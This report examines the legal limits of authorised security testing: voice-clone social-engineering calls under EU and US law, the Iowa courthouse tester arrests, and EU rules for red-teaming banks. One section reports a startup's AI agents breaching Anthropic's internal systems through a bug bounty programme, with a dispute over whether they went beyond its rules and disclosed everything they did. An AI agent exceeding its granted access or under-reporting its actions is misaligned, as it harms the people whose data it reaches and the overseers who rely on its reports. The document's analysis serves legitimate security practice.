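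The research exclusion covers systems and outputs used solely for scientific research and development. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation, so a listening study like that of Bhatti and colleagues would qualify, but a paid test of a client's help desk would not. The Act also excludes testing an AI system before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The lighter rules for fiction and satire apply only if the audience can see that the work is fictional or satirical.

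#### Who has to disclose

In the example, the testing firm is the deployer because it decided to clone a voice and how to use it. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A client that reviews the cover story and approves the voice, as Mandiant's did, is less clearly outside the definition. A client whose own administrator chooses an executive and uploads her voice to a training platform is probably a deployer itself.

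The duty extends to deployers outside the EU who direct AI output at people inside it, so the firm cannot avoid it by having its Chicago consultants call Munich. Deployers established in the EU are also covered, apparently even for calls to people outside it. If the firm's American and German offices are separate companies, the American one can make the Nashville calls with less exposure to the Act, as long as the German one does not control those calls.

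Firms that develop their own cloning systems may also be "providers" under the Act. If so, they must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and the Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the content that needs marking. Providers with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Real-time content that nobody records is exempt, but only if marking is technically unfeasible and the listener knows the content is artificial. If an autonomous voice agent makes the call in place of a consultant, the provider must also design it to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

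A deepfake made before 2 August 2026 needs no label afterwards. This exemption covers a firm's old recordings, but not new speech that a clone generates from that date on, even if the clone was trained in 2025.

#### What a breach could cost

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, which include many testing firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional, so a short test with a prompt debriefing should draw a much smaller fine. Anyone, including a help-desk agent who felt humiliated, can complain to the authorities if they have grounds to suspect a breach.

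The finance director's consent would not remove the duty to disclose, because that duty protects the listener, and the client cannot waive it either. Her consent still matters because, as the European Commission notes, deployers must also comply with data protection law and with laws that protect a person's rights over their image or voice. A labelled deepfake can still be unlawful if the person it imitates never agreed to it.

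### Illinois and the meaning of "voiceprint"

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 could give the finance director a strong claim against the Chicago office. Before a private company obtains someone's biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has achieved its purpose in collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. For a single test, that deadline would usually fall within weeks or months.

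People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation, or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one, without showing any further harm. In federal court, testers face more risk from failing to get consent than from failing to publish the schedule. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that a judge let a claim over collection without consent proceed but found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over the unpublished schedule.

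All of this depends on whether the testing firm has obtained a biometric identifier. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the Act's list of identifiers includes voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. But the Act does not define "voiceprint", and lawyers are disputing whether voice cloning involves one.

On 11 May 2026, a group of journalists, narrators and other voice professionals sued ElevenLabs, whose service Shapland used in his test. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that the voiceprint is the product itself, not "a backstage input". Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026) defines a voiceprint as a mathematical representation of acoustic features such as pitch, timbre and resonance, combined with a person's habits of speech. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) describes a suit by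 several of the same people against Google, which also relies on Illinois's Right of Publicity Act. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but if a court accepted the broad definition of a voiceprint, BIPA would cover a great deal of speech technology.

The plaintiffs have a reasonable argument because many cloning systems first turn a voice sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures how one speaker differs from others. Speaker-recognition software uses the same kind of list to identify people. The defendants can reply that a system that uses the numbers only to generate speech does not identify anyone.

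Courts disagree about how strong a defense that reply is. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a federal judge in southern Illinois held that plaintiffs need not allege that a company used their data for identification, according to the law firm Troutman. In *Delgado v. Meta*, which concerns audio from Facebook and Messenger, the dispute is over whether the company could identify people from the data. Meta argued that its privacy policy showed only that it might collect a recording, not a voiceprint. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge rejected this argument at an early stage but allowed Meta to raise it again. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the court refused to end the case in June 2026 because the parties still disputed whether Meta's voice-processing systems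 and account data could identify users.

Barnes & Thornburg concludes that companies risk litigation over voice data that could identify people, even if they never use it that way. On that view, the testing firm would be vulnerable, because it knows whose voice it modelled and probably has her name on file. But *Lewis* and *Delgado* did not involve clones, and neither did the case described in Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class*, in which an Illinois court let Siri users sue Apple as a group over alleged voiceprints. Courts do not appear to have decided whether a voice clone is a voiceprint or contains one.

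If it is, the company cannot sign the release for the finance director unless she has made it her legally authorised representative. Illinois lets an employer make a release a condition of employment, in sharp contrast to the European doubts about employee consent. The employee still has to sign it, and a vague clause in an old contract would not specify the purpose and duration. The company would generally also need her consent to share the data with a cloning vendor.

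The statute does not exempt security testing. It exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law, but a consultancy does not qualify merely by testing a bank. A firm that trained the clone in Munich would have a better defence, because the statute applies only if the relevant conduct took place mainly in Illinois.

### Tennessee's voice law and the NO FAKES bill

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice. Under the Act, "voice" includes a simulation that people can readily attribute to that individual. The right concerns the sound and not the data behind it, so the dispute over voiceprints does not arise.

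The call to Nashville is still unlikely to breach the Act by itself. The Act covers knowingly using someone's voice to advertise or sell, and making an unauthorised voice available to the public, and a private call to a help desk does neither. The testing firm would face legal trouble if it later played the recording in a sales presentation, which it may want to do after a successful test.

The law's provision on tools could cover more of what testers do. Someone can be liable for distributing, transmitting or otherwise making available software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorisation. The provider of a general voice service can argue that most of its customers clone voices lawfully, but the maker of a model trained only to imitate the finance director cannot argue this if she never agreed. The provision does not have the same express limit to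 making something available "to the public", so giving the model to the client or to another consultancy might be enough. Copying it between the firm's own computers is less likely to count. The courts do not appear to have settled either point. Permission has to come from her or from someone to whom she has licensed the right, so the company cannot give it without a licence.

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a similar right nationwide. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, and the committee sent it to the full Senate six days later. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

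As introduced in May, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would have imposed liability for making a replica available to the public without authorisation, or for offering the public a product primarily designed to replicate specific people without authorisation. That version probably would not have covered a private test call or a clone that never left the firm. But the committee replaced that entire text. Donaldson (2026), writing after the vote in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica. If producing one is enough, the testing firm would be liable as soon as it finished the clone, before making any test calls.

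The May text would have let an employer give permission if it held a licence from the employee. The licence had to be in writing, be signed by the employee or her representative, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. A licence for "business purposes" would hardly have been specific enough to cover a call asking a colleague for a password.

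Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists new exclusions for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, but not for commercial testers. The sponsors' summary, Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, says the bill would pre-empt future state laws, which suggests that Tennessee's existing Act would survive.

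### Telephone law and the call to Nashville

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, applied this restriction to cloned voices in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Callers who use such voices need the prior express consent of the person they call, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The finance director's agreement to have their voice cloned does not meet this requirement.

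The restriction covers residential lines, mobile phones and a few other categories such as emergency lines. It generally doesn't cover a help desk's ordinary business landline, but it does cover an employee who answers on a mobile. If the client pays for that mobile, it may be able to consent to the call. The FCC has in the past treated both the subscriber and the usual user of a number on a business plan as the "called party", but it has not considered a subscriber who consents so that somebody can deceive the user.

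Even with consent, a covert call would be difficult because FCC rules require an artificial or prerecorded message to begin by identifying the business responsible for it, which would give the test away. Unlawful calls can cost $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing.

#### Live voice conversion

The FCC did not mention software like NCC's, which changes a consultant's voice as he talks. It reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", and in NCC's method a person is speaking. But the FCC refused any exception for technologies that claim to be equivalent to a live agent. It also applied the restriction to technologies that use a recording of a real person to make it seem that the person is on the line.

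The FCC based this on an earlier ruling about soundboards, which let a live agent play recorded phrases to the person on the line. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) takes the ruling to cover calls in which a live agent controls the artificial voice. That is a sensible warning to clients, but an agent who chooses between recordings differs from a consultant who speaks every word. Testers who leave a voicemail in a cloned voice, as NetSPI's did, cannot rely on this distinction.

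The FCC could settle the point with a definition, and it sought comment on one in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a proposal published in September 2024. A court might still disagree, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act when they hear private lawsuits. Until a court or the FCC decides, a cautious firm would treat a converted voice as artificial when calling a mobile phone.

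#### False numbers and recorded calls

Mandiant's testers also used a false caller number, which is covered by a different federal law, the Truth in Caller ID Act. The Act forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. Client authorisation helps most under this law because it is good evidence of the tester's intent. A consultant who obtains a password for a report to the company that owns the account has a strong argument that he did not obtain it wrongfully. His argument is weaker if he displays the number of someone outside the company or collects information that the rules of engagement exclude.

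The Act has exceptions for law enforcement and court orders but not for testing, so the firm relies on its lack of wrongful intent. Courts do not seem to have decided how that standard applies to an authorised red team. American law does not require consent from the person whose number appears, although NCC asked for it in its demonstration. German law is stricter, since a caller generally needs a right to use the number displayed, whatever the caller's intent. The company can grant that right for its own numbers.

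Recording the call may also break the law. German criminal law forbids recording someone's private speech without authority, and the agent's employer cannot simply authorise it for him. Tennessee requires only the consultant's own consent. Illinois generally forbids secretly recording a private conversation unless everyone consents, so a consultant who calls Nashville from Chicago may have to follow the stricter rule. Taking notes instead avoids the problem and leaves the firm with no sample of the agent's voice to protect.

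### Redesigning the test

The rules put the power to permit the call in different hands.

| Rule | Whose agreement counts | Can the client give it? | What seems undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The finance director's, unless another lawful basis applies | No | Whether making a clone counts as processing biometric data to identify someone |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Nobody's, as the listener must be told | No | Whether a general announcement to staff could be enough |
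| Illinois biometric law | The finance director's, in writing | No, but it can require a release from employees | Whether a clone is a voiceprint |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The finance director's | Only with a licence from her | Whether giving a clone to a client makes it "available" |
| NO FAKES bill, as introduced | The finance director's, or a licence holder's | Only with a licence from her | Not yet law |
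| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | The called person's | Perhaps, on phones it pays for | Whether live conversion is an artificial voice |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Nobody's, as intent decides | No, but its authorisation is evidence of intent | How the intent test applies to red teams |

The firm can make the Nashville calls much safer legally by first getting the finance director's written agreement. The agreement should name the firm and any cloning vendor, say that the clone will be used to deceive her colleagues on a call, and give a date for destroying it. It would then serve as a release in Illinois and as authorisation in Tennessee. The consultants should ring the help desk's landline, display one of the company's own numbers as the caller ID, and take notes instead of recording.

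On the Commission's reading, the Munich calls are unlawful no matter who signs off on them. The firm can still have a consultant call in their own unaltered voice, using the finance director's name, the same story and the same caller number. This tests whether the agent calls back before resetting a password, but not what difference a familiar voice makes. The firm can measure that difference in Nashville by making some calls with the clone and some without it. German staff can hear the clone in a training session where the trainer announces it first.

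## The Iowa courthouse arrests and the limits of a client's permission

A company cannot sign away its finance director's rights in her own voice. Penetration testers have run into a similar problem with buildings. In September 2019, a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers inside a courthouse that the state's court system had hired them to break into. Their contract was with the state, but the county owned the building.

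### The contract and the break-ins

Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test the courts' computer systems and buildings. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, later said the company had done a similar job for the same client three years earlier.

The courts' information technology staff made the agreement with Coalfire. The price was $75,000, and the contract described a physical penetration test as one that "targets your facilities/buildings/locations", according to a September report by the Associated Press (2019). Coalfire planned to "attempt to collect physical documentation" at three named sites: the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, which houses the Iowa Supreme Court; the Polk County Courthouse, also in Des Moines; and the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

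Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who carried out the physical tests, say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that they were authorised to test five sites and that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. They got into all five. At the Judicial Branch Building, a state trooper came across them, checked their authorisation and let them continue. Their contact at the courts found their business card on his desk the next morning and emailed to congratulate them.

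The Associated Press (2019) reported in October, however, that officials learned only later that the men had entered that building and the Polk County Courthouse undetected. If the testers' account of the email is right, at least one official knew about an overnight entry and was pleased with it.

The testers reached the Dallas County Courthouse late at night and found a door unlocked. They closed it, then got past it to document the weakness, and set off the alarm. They kept testing inside the building while they waited for someone to respond.

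### The letter and the arrest

Testers who enter buildings usually carry a letter that names the client and lists people who can confirm the job. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends that security guards know how to verify testers through a document or a contact. In Adel, verification worked at first. Six deputies and officers checked the testers' identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. The pair stayed to answer questions and give advice on security. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the officers' investigation "surprisingly jovial" and adds that the officers had trouble opening the courthouse with their own key cards.

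Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. According to Diaz, he spent less than a minute with the two men before deciding to jail them. Leonard maintained that the state had no authority to allow a break-in at a county building. Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped* describes the same dispute, which arose because the county owned and operated the courthouse. The letter could prove that the courts had hired the testers, but not that the courts had the right to let them in.

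De Mercurio and Wynn faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. In their account, written after they had sued the sheriff, they say their bond was ten times the normal amount and that he did not tell the magistrate who their client was. They say she later attested that she would probably have released them had she known.

By the end of October, prosecutors had reduced the charge from third-degree burglary to misdemeanour trespass (Dissent, 2019, *It's "completely ridiculous" that pentesters are still facing criminal charges in Iowa*). Burglary generally requires intent to commit a further crime inside, which is hard to attribute to people who wait for the police. Trespass generally requires less, so the new charge depended more directly on whether the courts' permission was valid. Leonard kept saying publicly that the men had acted illegally (Briefly, *County pays $600,000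 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). McAndrew wanted the charges dropped, and prosecutors dropped them in January 2020. Security Boulevard (2020) welcomed the news but asked who would get the arrest records expunged.

The client gave the testers little support in public. State Court Administration apologised to both counties' sheriffs and boards of supervisors in a statement that Security Boulevard (2019) reproduced. The state's chief justice also apologised at a state senate hearing, according to Security Today's *Justice Apologizes For Iowa Court System Authorizing Security Vulnerability Testing* (2019).

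### Two gaps in the permission

The courts and Coalfire disagreed about what the contract allowed. The state said it had wanted a test of electronic access to court records and had not asked anyone to force "entry into a building". That is hard to reconcile with the contract, which named three buildings and included a plan to collect documents there. But a tester could collect documents by walking in at midday with a plausible story, so the wording did not settle when or how the testers could enter.

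According to a statement published by the local radio station KJAN (2019), the two organisations "believed they were in agreement" about the physical tests. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels investigated for the courts and found ambiguous contract language, poor management, and misunderstandings over whether testers could enter courthouses after business hours. The agreement consisted of at least five documents, including a service order, the rules of engagement and a separate "Social Engineering Authorization", which left plenty of room for inconsistency. The chief justice then issued new rules for security tests, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*.

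A clearer contract would have prevented that disagreement, but not the dispute with the sheriff. Even if the state had told the testers in writing to open a particular door in Adel at midnight, it would still have been giving permission to enter a building that belonged to the county.

The state's position had some support, since its courts sat in the building and the test was meant to protect their records. An occupier can often admit people to the rooms it uses, but it is less clear that it can let them bypass an outside door at night and set off an alarm that the county's deputies have to answer.

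No court decided whether the test was authorised. The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard, and on 21 January 2026 they agreed to drop the case for $600,000. The agreement has no confidentiality clause, because one party is a government body. De Mercurio and Wynn write that it "confirms" that their work was authorised, but a settlement cannot establish that. The county may have paid because the arrest was hard to defend, since six officers had already told the men they could leave. An arrest can be wrongful even if the permission for the test was defective, as long as the testers had good reason to rely on it.

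The court system, whose permission had not protected the testers from arrest, was not a defendant and so paid nothing towards the settlement. Diaz says the legislature had given the court system immunity, and he describes the affair as a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. The testers spent more than six years trying to restore their reputations. They say Iowa responded to the case with restrictions that severely limit this kind of testing.

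### What rules of engagement normally contain

Under NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the rules give a team authority to carry out defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". In Adel, they could supply only the permissions that the client had the power to give. Published standards are meant to catch this problem during planning. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the planning section of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), separates the scope, or what the testers will attack, from the rules on how they will attack it. In practice, one set of documents usually covers both.

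| Term | PTES | Scarfone and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | List the targets and dates, confirm that the client owns the targets, and put any extra work in a signed document | Check that every public internet address on the list belongs to the client |
| Excluded methods | Agree on hours, lock picks, attacks that could crash a system, and cover stories | Respect client bans on particular tools or times, and stop before causing damage |
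| Emergency contacts | List people at the client, the testing firm and each target organisation, with two ways to reach each at any hour | Give guards a document or a contact so that they can verify the testers |
| Third-party permission | Get it from the provider as well as the client | Get written consent from other owners of the network |
| Evidence | Encrypt it, clean machines after each job, and prove access without opening personal files | Plan how to collect, store, send and destroy data |
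| Indemnity | The client agrees not to hold testers liable for crashes | Lawyers may add indemnities or limits on liability |

Several PTES questions would have exposed the problem in Adel. Its checklist for physical tests covers whether the building is a shared facility, whether a third party employs the guards, and whether local law allows lock picks. It also warns that the target organisation "may not be the customer", and calls for two technical contacts at each target. If Coalfire and the courts had treated Dallas County as a target organisation, they would have had to list a contact there.

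Diaz says the courts' test was to be kept secret from law enforcement so that the results would be valid. But a county supervisor could have approved it in confidence without warning the deputies on duty. This might have been awkward to arrange, and the supervisor might have refused, but a refusal would have been much better for the testers than an arrest.

Indemnity would not have helped the arrested testers much in jail. The PTES clause stops a client from suing over a system that crashes, and a broader indemnity might pay for a lawyer, but neither binds a prosecutor. PTES tells individual testers to check local law themselves, because each of them "ultimately will have to answer for any transgressions", whatever their employer's lawyers may have said.

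Limits on method are especially important in social engineering. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* shows how easily a tester can overstep, for example by pushing an employee too far on the phone or asking an overly personal question in a fake email. A technical exclusion ("do not touch this server") is easier to follow than a limit on how hard to press a worried help-desk agent.

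#### Impersonating a real person

Neither standard requires a real person's consent to an impersonation. Under PTES, the client must approve in writing every pretext (the false story the testers tell) before the test. Testers using the checklist ask the client for the email addresses and phone numbers of the people to be deceived, but the checklist does not mention the person whose identity the testers borrow. A client could meet the approval requirement by authorizing "a call from the finance director" without telling her. PTES warns that European privacy laws can significantly change how testers carry out social engineering, which might lead a careful team to discover the problem.

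Scarfone and colleagues give an example closer to the voice-cloning scenario, in which a tester calls the help desk posing as a user and asks for a password reset. They do not discuss whether that user should agree to the impersonation. In 2008 a tester who posed as an employee used that person's name and job title, and the employee lost little if the tester threw away any record of them afterwards.

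The Penetration Testing Execution Standard has a similar gap in its rules on client data. It prohibits testers from sharing data with third parties without the client's prior consent. If the manufacturer supplied recordings of its meetings, testers would need its consent under this rule before uploading them to a voice-cloning service, but they would not need consent from the finance director speaking in the recordings.

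### Cloud hosts, courthouses and voices

The rule on third-party permission is a better model for voices. If the manufacturer runs its payroll application on a cloud company's servers, it can allow testers to attack the application, but the same physical machines may hold other customers' data. PTES therefore says that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". The provider has to agree to the test, and it should name a security contact in case the testers find a flaw that affects its other customers. Some providers have their own request forms, and CND's *Security Assessment*, on a California government website, includes a template letter asking an outside vendor to approve a test.

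Security firms already accept that a client can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The manufacturer controls its help desk and the finance director's work account and job title, but it does not control her voice or the cloud company's servers. A firm that asks the cloud company for permission should therefore ask her too.

The comparison is imperfect, but some of the differences strengthen the case for asking the employee. The Iowa courts used the courthouse, which gave them something like a tenant's claim to it, but an employer has no similar claim to an employee's voice. Testers also leave a building when the job ends, but they may keep a voice clone for years.

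The need for secrecy was also a better excuse in Iowa. Local officers' response could be part of what the test measured, so telling the sheriff might have spoiled it, whereas asking the finance director does not usually spoil a test of the help desk.

The legal comparison is weaker. Owners have a well-established right to keep people out of their buildings, and a tester who enters without valid permission can be jailed the same night, but rights over a voice vary from place to place. The Iowa case shows that a client can sincerely believe it has given enough permission and be wrong. Because the rights differ, it cannot show that cloning a voice without consent is unlawful.

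Asking a cloud provider for permission is also a poor model for asking an employee. A provider is a business that can publish a policy, approve a hundred tests a year and refuse one without embarrassment. An employee can't refuse as easily when her manager asks to clone her voice.

The most important difference may be who suffers from the mistake. In Adel the testers suffered, and that gave every other firm a strong reason to check who owned a building before entering it. If testers clone a technician's voice without asking and the file leaks, the technician suffers most and may never learn where the clone came from. Testing firms have less reason to correct that mistake, so clients would have to require the technician's consent in the contract.

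### Cathedral and the open invitation

Some testers have no contract with the organisation they attack. In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays for useful reports if the researchers follow its published rules. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had used such a programme to find routes into sensitive internal systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in, but the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules.

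*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the *Washington Post* had reviewed. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. They got in through flaws in business software made by other companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may cover only the approach that worked.

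#### Whether the rules allowed it

Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the company's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting. Both claims could be partly true, since a researcher can open very few files and still leave some of them out of the report.

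This differs from the failure of permission in Iowa. De Mercurio and Wynn's client had chosen them and signed for specific buildings, whereas Cathedral had an invitation that was open to many researchers and lasted only as long as Cathedral kept to the conditions. If Anthropic is right about the missing disclosures, Cathedral may have begun with permission and then gone outside it. An outsider cannot judge this without the programme's terms and a full log of what the agents did.

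The software suppliers raise the same problem as Dallas County. Anthropic could invite researchers to attack its own accounts and settings, but it could not automatically give permission on behalf of the companies that made the software. Anthropic disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed a fix, so at least part of the fault seems to have been in the products. Under the PTES rule, Cathedral would have needed the suppliers' permission to attack any service they hosted. In Yildirim's account, neither company's public position addresses whether Cathedral had that permission.

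An open programme also gives up most of the control a client has when it hires a firm. One of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic might well have preferred other testers for its personnel files. But Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered the risk from connected outside software common, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

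#### What the agents reached

The two sides' lists of data are easier to reconcile. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers accessed a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Cathedral's list of transcripts, pay and chat messages is more embarrassing but does not contradict those denials. According to 凤凰网科技, the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, so the material could matter to a competitor even without code.

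Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic thought Cathedral exaggerated what the findings meant for national security, while Cathedral's draft called them a wake-up call for American companies.

Yildirim does not report whether Cathedral copied the files it had access to or still has any of them. Under PTES, testers should prove access with file names, permissions or record counts, so that they never need to hold the contents. This matters more when AI agents do the work, because an agent can open and save thousands of records before anyone reviews its choices. The employees whose salaries were in those systems had no part in the bounty programme, and only Anthropic's rules protected them from a researcher who kept a copy.

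## European rules for attack tests on banks

EU law requires large European banks to commission attacks on their own live systems, and a public authority reviews the testers, the targets and the plan before the attack begins. By contrast, Coalfire and the Iowa courts settled the terms of their test between themselves, and Anthropic wrote the rules of its own bug bounty programme. The EU rules are the most detailed public rules for commercial red teams, but they do not require testers to ask a person's permission before cloning their voice.

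The duty to run these tests comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), where the term for them is threat-led penetration testing. The testers copy the methods of the criminals or state hackers most likely to attack the bank. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the procedure. It follows TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes and national authorities may adopt. The ECB announced a revision to match DORA in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), and the revised *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) can serve as a handbook for a DORA test. The delegated regulation is binding, but some of the protections for individuals appear only in the ECB's documents, which mix the regulation's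 requirements with advice.

### Which institutions have to hold a test

Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though the authority can ask for tests more or less often. The article exempts microenterprises and certain other firms.

The European Commission sets thresholds that exclude most financial institutions from required attack tests. A bank qualifies for testing if regulators have classed it as systemically important or if it belongs to a group with that status. A payment company qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. The rules also cover central securities depositories, clearing houses, the largest trading venues and very large insurers. An authority can excuse an institution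 whose risks do not justify a test, and it can add one below the thresholds after assessing its importance and its technology. The ECB is the testing authority for the significant banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

### From notification to attestation

The authority starts by notifying the bank and assigning a test manager and at least one deputy. Within three months, the bank submits a project plan, appoints someone to lead the test and chooses a code name. Within six months of the notification, it submits a document listing the critical functions that the test will cover, such as payments, and the "flags" that the testers will try to reach in the systems supporting those functions. Both the bank's management body and the authority must approve this document.

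A small control team runs the test from inside the bank. Only this team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test. The blue team, the staff who defend the bank, learn of it after the attack is over. The European Commission lists help-desk work among the blue team's typical tasks. Control team members must be senior enough to hear about security incidents early, because they have to stop the bank's response from escalating if someone notices the attack. The ECB's example of escalation is a report to law enforcement, which Coalfire's testers in Dallas County had nobody in place to prevent.

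Next, an outside company spends about four weeks gathering intelligence. Its report covers likely attackers and what they could find out about the bank, including employees' passwords, lookalike web addresses, ways into the buildings and useful posts by staff. The report would therefore be useful to a real attacker before the testers have done anything. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), the company should find out who the crucial employees are and "whether they are 'usable' for the attack". A finance director with an hour of speeches on YouTube would be usable as a source for a voice clone, though the guidance was probably not written with that in mind.

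The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the intelligence company's proposals. One can be what the ECB calls Scenario X, which is based on a threat that nobody has seen yet. A cloned-voice call would not need that exception, since criminals already make such calls. After the authority approves the intelligence report, including the chosen scenarios, the testers write a detailed attack plan that lists permitted and forbidden methods. Both the authority and the control team must approve the plan.

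The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the control team and the authority every week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so they can test the defences further in. The control team can suspend the attack if it threatens real damage. If the blue team catches the testers and there is no other way to continue, the two sides can finish the test together, with the authority's agreement.

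Once the attack ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own, listing what it detected. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay it step by step and work through alternatives the testers had no chance to try. After the authority checks both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. If every party used all the time available, even a test with the shortest permitted attack phase would take more than 14 months, not counting the authority's reviews.

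At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that the bank ran it properly. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the ECB stresses that nobody passes or fails. The authority can withhold the attestation if one of the parties cheats or compromises the test's safety or secrecy. The European Commission also tells control teams to treat unethical conduct as a risk to the attestation. If testers bully a help-desk agent, their client could therefore lose more than a year's work, so the client has a reason to restrain them.

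### Who may carry out the attack

Article 27 of DORA, as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". They must either be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or commit to a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also supply an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, including how they protect the bank's confidential information.

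The European Commission turns these general standards into conditions that a bank can check:

| Condition | External testers | Internal testers |
|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager with five years' experience and two others with two years each | A leader and two others, all employed by the bank or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months |
| Track record | Five references for the firm, and five earlier tests between the team members | A bank policy with criteria for competence, plus training |
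| Insurance | Cover for professional liability, including misconduct and negligence | No separate rule, though the authority considers the external standards |
| Independence | No defensive work for the bank at the same time, and separation from the intelligence team | A policy on conflicts of interest |
| Limits on use | None, but the authority can block the contract | The authority's approval, and external testers at least every third test |

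A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. Significant banks cannot use internal testers, and the company that gathers the intelligence must always be external.

The ECB adds background checks, and it doubts that certificates alone prove much. It notes that some exams are multiple choice, that colleagues can help with unsupervised ones, and that some of the answers are online. It therefore advises banks to question the testers themselves. It also recommends a new provider for every test, to get a fresh view of the bank's defences. Changing providers means that more firms will have held the bank's secrets, so it matters more that each firm deletes them.

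The insurance requirement does not guarantee compensation for an employee whose cloned voice leaks. DORA's wording on redress concerns the bank's business risks. A policy might also pay the employee, depending on its terms and on whether she has a legal claim against the testers.

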